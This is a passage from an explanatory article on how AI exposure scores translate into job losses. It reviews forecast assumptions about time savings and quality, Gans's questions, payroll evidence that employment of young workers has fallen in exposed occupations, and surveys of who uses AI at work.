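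The table also leaves out the extra sales that a better product brings. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that spending 10 percent more time on each unit improves quality by 10 percent, which raises sales by 5 percent. If every adopter spent all of the saved time on quality, quality would rise by 20 percent and employment at those firms by 10 percent. Employment across the whole occupation would rise by 3.2 percent. The same exposure score and tool would then be compatible with anything from a 4.5 percent fall in employment to a 3.2 percent rise.

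No researcher has measured θ. In the survey of American finance chiefs, part of small firms' productivity gain went into neither revenue nor job cuts. If that part was all better quality, θ would be about 0.4, but the survey data can't establish that it was.

### Losses that the calculation misses

Each step in the reworked forecast makes the loss smaller. Several things that it leaves out would make it larger.

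The exposure scores are based on old models. Eloundou and colleagues' raters judged tasks by the models then available in ChatGPT, which included the GPT-3.5 family but not GPT-4. Richmond's April 2026 framework still takes its technical exposure from those ratings. Richmond notes that two of a software developer's tasks, training users and meeting with management, got lower ratings but that AI can now do both in some formats.

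Estimates of time savings are also dated. *AI Economics* (2026), a post on a personal website, compares Acemoglu's inputs with those that Anthropic published in January 2026. Both cover a little under a fifth of the wage bill. Acemoglu relied on experiments from 2022 and 2023, in which people worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI. Anthropic used conversations with Claude from late 2025 and estimated that people worked 9 to 12 times as fast. People tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well, so the second range is too high for exposed work in general. Anthropic's estimate of how much AI adds to productivity growth falls from 1.8 percentage points a year to between 0.7 and 1.2 once its analysts allow for failures and new bottlenecks. But if AI saved 90 percent rather than 40 percent of the time on exposed tasks, the last line of the reworked forecast would rise from 2.2 to 5 percent.

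A forecast of jobs on company payrolls also misses freelancers. *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports that demand on online labor markets for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 percent.

The forecast also leaves out people whom firms would otherwise have hired. The reworked version starts from 100,000 existing workers. If the occupation would have grown to 110,000 without AI but has 98,000 with it, the loss is 12,000 jobs, not 2,000. Goldman's historical evidence may understate this loss of hiring. Zhao reports that Briggs also studied 25 occupations that technology had hit especially hard, such as file clerks and proofreaders. The rate at which people left or lost their jobs rose in 19 of them, by an average of 3.8 points. Hiring rates fell in 13, by an average of 0.7 points. In the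 Copilot and Danish studies, by contrast, firms adjusted mainly by hiring less. If firms keep adjusting this way, layoff announcements will be a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs, and a ratio based on older technologies will give too little weight to reduced hiring.

Rival firms can lose jobs too. In the reworked forecast, the 68 percent of workers at firms without AI keep their jobs, and lower prices save 960 jobs at the adopters. If the adopters took all of the extra sales from competitors, the competitors would lose at least 960 jobs, since they need more hours per unit, and the total loss would return to 3,200 or slightly more.

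Finally, θ can fall in a recession. Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, held steady while the economy grew, dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. Lichtenberg reports that employment in the 25 occupations fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point rise in the national unemployment rate. A firm may therefore let its staff spend saved time on better work in good years and cut jobs when sales weaken. If all the adopters in the example did this, the job loss would rise from 2.2 to 4.5 percent with no change in the technology.

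Briggs's data fit this account but don't establish it, because they show when routine jobs disappeared but not how the workers had spent their time beforehand. Some may have been idle. Still, a forecaster who measured θ during an expansion would have reason to expect a lower value in the next recession.

### Gans's questions

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, published in July 2026, Gans argues that counting exposed tasks is the right place to begin, and that the trouble starts when a forecaster crosses them off a job one by one. He lists six questions to ask about an occupation before turning its score into a forecast:

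1. *Which tasks are exposed?* They may be minor chores, expert work or a bottleneck on which everything else depends. Two occupations with the same average score can differ completely in this respect.
2. *What expertise remains?* Thompson gives two examples. Satellite navigation took over the hardest part of driving a taxi, knowing the streets, so more people could do the job and wages fell. Spell checkers took over the easiest part of proofreading, which left fewer proofreaders with higher pay.
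3. *Does freed attention improve quality?* A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents may prepare a better strategy.
4. *Will firms redraw the job?* If AI reads scans, a hospital might combine a radiologist's conversations with doctors and the supervision of the AI in one role, or split them between two specialists.
5. *How elastic is demand?* Lower costs and better service have to expand the market enough to support the additional work.
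6. *What do the data miss?* A programmer might use the saved time to polish a tool that is fun to work on. The job has changed, but hours and pay have not.

The questions cover most of what the simple multiplication leaves out, but they don't fully capture θ. Gans asks whether workers *can* use freed time to do the rest of the job better, but not whether their employer will let them. *O-Ring Automation* assumes the employer will.

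A reader of the essay raised a deeper objection, that exposure scores require tasks to be stable, countable units, while Gans describes firms that keep regrouping them. Eloundou and colleagues had acknowledged a similar problem with their own ratings. Freund and Mann's method partly addresses this objection, though its estimates describe jobs as they were before AI. They grouped O\*NET's tasks into 38 categories and estimated how much time each occupation spends on each one, which replaces counts of tasks with hours. Only 2 percent of occupations spend more than half of their time on a single category, so most jobs include different kinds of work that an employer could regroup.

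Gans replies to such doubts that exposure measures "tell us where to look." Scores can do that even if they are useless for counting jobs. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes how researchers combine them with data on where people live and who does which job to find the places and groups that AI may affect most. For example, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that in high-income countries, 8.5 percent of women's jobs are highly exposed, compared with 3.9 percent of men's. A government deciding where to put a job center can use that difference without knowing whether the jobs will shrink, grow or change.

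To get from there to a number of jobs, Gans wants researchers to collect data on how long workers spend on each task before and after their employer adopts AI, and on the quality of the tasks that remain. With these data and a count of output, a researcher could calculate θ for a single occupation instead of guessing that it is one half.

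## How exposure scores compare with what has happened to jobs

Researchers can already compare exposure scores with payrolls, résumés and surveys of who uses AI, though nobody yet collects the data on hours and quality that Gans wants. So far, high scores have been associated with falling employment mainly among workers in their early twenties, and the association is weak or absent for older workers.

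### Young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They sorted occupations into fifths by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. From late 2022 to July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths fell by 6 percent, while employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in those occupations grew by more than 9 percent. After adjusting for shocks that hit a whole firm at once, the researchers estimated a 13 percent relative decline in employment for young workers in the most exposed occupations.

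Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data to June 2026 in a revision published in August.

| Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths of occupations | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, other three fifths | +10% |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
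| All ages, all occupations | +6% |

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations stands at 89 percent of its 2022 level, 19 percent below the 110 percent it would have reached if it had also grown by 10 percent. The same gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

The 19 percent is a gap between two groups, so it can be larger than the share of jobs lost. Of every 1,000 young workers in the sample in 2022, about 570 were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and 430 were in the rest. By 2026, the first group had fallen to about 507 and the second had grown to about 473. Suppose that everyone whom AI kept out of an exposed job found a less exposed one. Without AI, both groups would then have shrunk by 2 percent, to about 559 and 421. AI would have reduced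 the number of young workers in the exposed occupations by 9 percent, not 19, and would not have reduced the total number of young people employed. That is an extreme case, but some movement of this kind is likely.

The gap came from hiring. Fewer young workers left their employers after 2022, and departures fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth as in the least exposed fifth. Firms in the Copilot and Danish studies also shrank by hiring less.

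The score still mispredicts many individual occupations. Young workers' employment rose in about 30 percent of the occupations in the most exposed fifth and did not rise in about 40 percent of those in the least exposed fifth.

### Occupations where AI automates and where it augments

The 2025 version of the study became well known for finding that young workers' jobs declined where AI automates work but not where it augments it. To separate the two, the researchers used Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a whole task or only passes error messages back to the model. It counts as augmentation if the user refines a draft with the model, learns from the model or asks it to check finished work.

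Employment of the youngest workers fell in the occupations with the highest share of automation, but grew about as fast in those with the highest share of augmentation as in any other occupations. The 2026 revision considers both shares and overall Claude use together. An occupation whose automation share was one standard deviation higher had about 10 percentage points less employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds, and the effect shrank with age. A higher augmentation share went with slightly faster growth among workers over 40.

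The 2025 data don't directly show whether firms' uses of AI explain where exposure scores go wrong. They cover people using Claude's consumer application, and the labels describe how each person divided a task with the model. An employer can keep or dismiss staff whether the use is labeled automation or augmentation, as the layoffs at Block showed. Occupations with the lowest augmentation shares also have hardly any Claude use, so comparing them with high-augmentation occupations partly compares low AI use with high AI use. In later releases of Anthropic's data, the link with automation held, but the pattern for augmentation was mixed.

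The records may also assign conversations to the wrong occupations. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that the software that sorts chats usually doesn't know the user's job. More than 15 percent of the ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's data count as "Edit written materials or documents," a task that belongs to occupations employing only 2.4 percent of workers. A lawyer editing a brief and a scientist editing a paper are both counted under that task. Random errors would tend to hide a real difference between occupations, but systematic errors could create a false one.

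### How much of the gap AI explains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. Their most serious caution is about education. Young workers' employment growth was about 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap fell to 9 points and was barely distinguishable from chance. The payroll data can't show whether employers want fewer graduates for some other reason, in which case AI explains at most 9 points of the gap, or whether AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect.

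Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Brookings describes research finding that job postings in exposed occupations started to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, when interest rates were rising. A general slowdown in hiring could have a similar effect, because it most hurts people about to enter the labor market, and young people often enter exposed occupations after college, at 22 or later.

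Interest rates are probably not the main reason for the gap. It kept widening long after rates peaked, and it barely changed when the researchers controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. It also appeared among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree. By November 2022 the exposed occupations were back to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position, so the later decline did not just reverse an earlier boom.

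The ADP sample also raises doubts because it has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole economy, and it includes only firms that survived the entire period. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that the gap is smaller in national surveys and that most of the discrepancy is in education, health care and public administration. After they improved their data processing, the estimates that allow for firm-wide hiring also became more sensitive to technical choices. The 19 percent figure is therefore a reliable description of these firms' payrolls but a much less reliable estimate of AI's effect on young Americans' employment.

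### Studies that find little effect

Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no relation between changes in employment or unemployment and measures of exposure, automation or augmentation. The lab's researchers wrote for Brookings that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had stayed steady for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab's 2026 findings were similar. In June, Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reported that people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed longer than before. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth repeats the lab's own caveat that the strength of its findings depends on separating AI from other shocks to the labor market.

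These results are compatible with a large gap among young workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment in the ADP sample in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), and about 57 percent of them were in exposed occupations, so this group was 4.2 percent of all workers in the sample. If its employment is 19 percent lower than it would otherwise be, the shortfall is less than 1 percent of total employment, spread over three and a half years. A comparison of whole occupations would easily miss it. The government's monthly household survey is also poorly suited to detecting it, because it covers only about 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages, while the ADP data include at least 250,000 workers aged 22 to 25.

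Researchers who look at young workers separately tend to find declines in employment or hiring in occupations more exposed to AI. In a Dallas Fed analysis, *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) found a correlation between exposure and falling employment only for younger workers. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) found no effect on unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but they did find a 14 percent relative decline in young people's entry into such jobs, which they describe as barely statistically significant. Massenkoff and McCrory work for Anthropic, which makes one of the AI systems in question.

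### When AI affects a few tasks and when it affects most of them

An occupation's standard exposure score is the same at every employer, whether or not the employer uses AI. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, calculated separate scores for each firm from the AI it had built. They searched LinkedIn résumés for people who develop AI at listed American companies and extracted about a million descriptions of what the systems do. They then used software to match the wording of each description to the closest of about 20,000 tasks from O\*NET. At JPMorgan Chase, systems for detecting fraud and forecasting matched most closely with the work of accountants, auditors and other financial specialists. At Walmart, systems for pricing and supply chains matched with the work of purchasing managers and buyers.

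Firms came to need people less for the exposed tasks. When a task's exposure at a firm was one standard deviation higher, the firm later asked for the related skills about 2 percent less often in its job advertisements.

Employment in an occupation depended on how exposure was spread across its tasks. Suppose two occupations have ten tasks each. In one, AI can do a fifth of the work in every task. In the other, it can do all of two tasks and none of the other eight. Average exposure is 20 percent in both, but only workers in the second can leave the exposed tasks to AI and put their effort into the rest. Hampole and colleagues contrast a customer service chatbot, which affects most of an agent's tasks, with software that files expense reports, which takes over one task.

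| Effect over five years, 2014–23 data | |
|---|---|
| Average exposure one standard deviation higher | Occupation's share of the firm's employment falls by about 14.5% |
| Exposure more concentrated in a few tasks, by one standard deviation | Share rises by about 7.5% |
| Both effects together, best-paid (most exposed) occupations compared with the lowest-paid | About 3.1% fewer jobs within the firm |
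| The same comparison, with the faster growth of firms that adopt AI | Slight gain for the most exposed |

Like Babina and colleagues, Hampole and colleagues used the universities where firms had long recruited to separate AI's effect from the growth that adopters would have had anyway. Business, finance and engineering jobs lost nearly 2 percent of their share of employment over five years. Food preparation jobs also lost share, even though AI hardly affects their tasks, because restaurants and similar employers adopt less AI and grow more slowly. Differences in exposure, including how much AI each occupation's employers used, explain about 14 percent of the variation in how occupations' employment shares changed.

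The effect of concentration is the best evidence so far for the mechanism in the O-ring model, because these firms kept more people where workers had other tasks to turn to. The workers may have done those tasks better or just done more of them. Résumés and job advertisements don't show which, so the study can't be used to estimate θ.

The data also end in 2023, when most business AI was still built for one purpose. A language model can draft, search, summarize and answer questions within the same job, so exposure to it may be spread across more tasks. Workers would then have fewer unaffected tasks to turn to, and the offset would be smaller than for earlier systems.

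### Who uses AI

A score can also fail because nobody in the occupation uses the technology. Bick and colleagues ran four surveys of about 5,000 American adults each between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation, then asked which ones the worker does and which of those the worker regularly uses generative AI for.

By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used AI for their jobs. At least a fifth of workers used it in more than 80 percent of occupations, but more than 70 percent of workers used it in only about 15 percent of occupations. No single task reached 70 percent use, and fewer than 3 percent of tasks passed 50 percent.

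The three versions of the score by Eloundou and colleagues differ greatly in how well they predict this use. The version that counts only tasks a chat model could speed up by itself explains 5 percent of the differences in adoption between occupations. Including tasks that need added software raises this to 40 percent if those tasks count as half and 50 percent if they count in full. The score is much worse at predicting whether a particular person uses AI. Even a person's exact occupation explains less than 18 percent of the differences between individuals, and the best exposure scores explain about 8 or 9 percent.

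The largest misses show a pattern. Here the predicted figure is the adoption rate that would fit the occupation's exposure score.

| Occupation | Predicted share using AI | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
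| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |

Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers face rules about confidential data and have little freedom to change how they work, while teachers and executives can decide this for themselves. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Some figures are rough, because an occupation needed only 20 respondents to be included. With 20 respondents, the true rate behind a reported 60 percent could easily be 40 or 80 percent.

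Only 30 percent of customer service representatives in the survey said they used AI, yet young workers' employment in customer service has clearly fallen in the ADP data. One possible reason is that the survey counts only AI that workers know they are using. When a firm uses a chatbot to answer customers, as Klarna did, its agents may never use the chatbot themselves, and the agents it replaced no longer answer surveys about that job. Low reported use by workers is therefore weak evidence that a firm has not automated their work.

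Much of the variation in AI use comes from differences between people. Information about the task explained 11 percent of the variation, and adding the worker's identity raised this to 44 percent. People who had used AI for at least six months applied it to 0.4 more tasks than newer users with similar jobs. They may just be keener on AI, but workers whose other tasks are ones where AI is common were also more likely to use it for a given task. Bick and colleagues think people learn to use AI on one task and carry the skill to others. If so, workers will use AI for more tasks even if the models stop improving.

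### Four reasons a high score may not cost jobs

An occupation with a high exposure score may keep its workers for four main reasons. Firms may not be using AI. They may be using the time AI saves to improve their output, which is the quality-augmenting use. Cheaper output may have increased sales enough to keep everyone busy. Or firms may be waiting for people to leave, in which case the cuts are still to come.

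| Reason employment has held up | AI in use | Paid hours per unit | Units sold | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adoption | No | Same | Same | Same |
| Gains spent on quality | Yes | Same | Same, or more if customers respond | Better |
| Higher demand | Yes | Fewer | More | Same |
| Delay | Yes | Same for now | Same | Same, or a little better for now |

Payrolls look the same in all four rows, so researchers can't tell the rows apart from any of the employment studies without more data. They could identify the firms without AI by combining records of software payments with surveys of workers. They need both because workers don't see every system and payments don't show whether anyone uses a subscription. They could identify higher demand from unit sales and prices, but not from sales revenue alone.

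Delayed cuts are the hardest to tell from better quality, because work may also improve for a while before the cuts come. Researchers could use staff turnover to test for delay. If the support department that needs only 85 of its 100 agents stops hiring and loses two a month, it gets down to 85 in about eight months. A department that loses one every two months would still have 94 after a year. If both firms wanted better answers instead, they would replace the people who leave and stay at 100. ADP's records show who joins and leaves each firm, so researchers could compare exposed occupations with high and low turnover. They would also need a direct measure of quality, such as repeat tickets or errors, to check that a department with stable staff was improving its service.

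The reasons exposure scores and job outcomes differ seem to vary from case to case. For receptionists, the simplest explanation is lack of adoption, since only 8 percent of them use AI, although that figure would not include firms' automated phone systems. Higher demand could explain the results for the listed companies that Hampole and colleagues studied, because those that adopted AI grew faster, but they may have taken some of that growth from competitors. A delayed effect fits the ADP data on young workers, whose numbers in exposed occupations have fallen further behind each year without a rise in departures.

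The most important unclear case is experienced workers, whose employment in exposed occupations has grown. Firms may be keeping them because their judgment improves the product, because sales are rising, or because employers cut entry-level hiring first. The ADP study found that experienced workers did better in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and mentoring and rarely write down. This supports the view that AI makes these workers more valuable, but it doesn't show whether their employers use them to improve quality or to increase output.

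Denmark is closest to having the necessary data, since researchers there can link firms' use of AI to payrolls and company accounts. If they also had a count of units and a measure of quality, even for a few industries such as customer support or bookkeeping, they could calculate θ directly.
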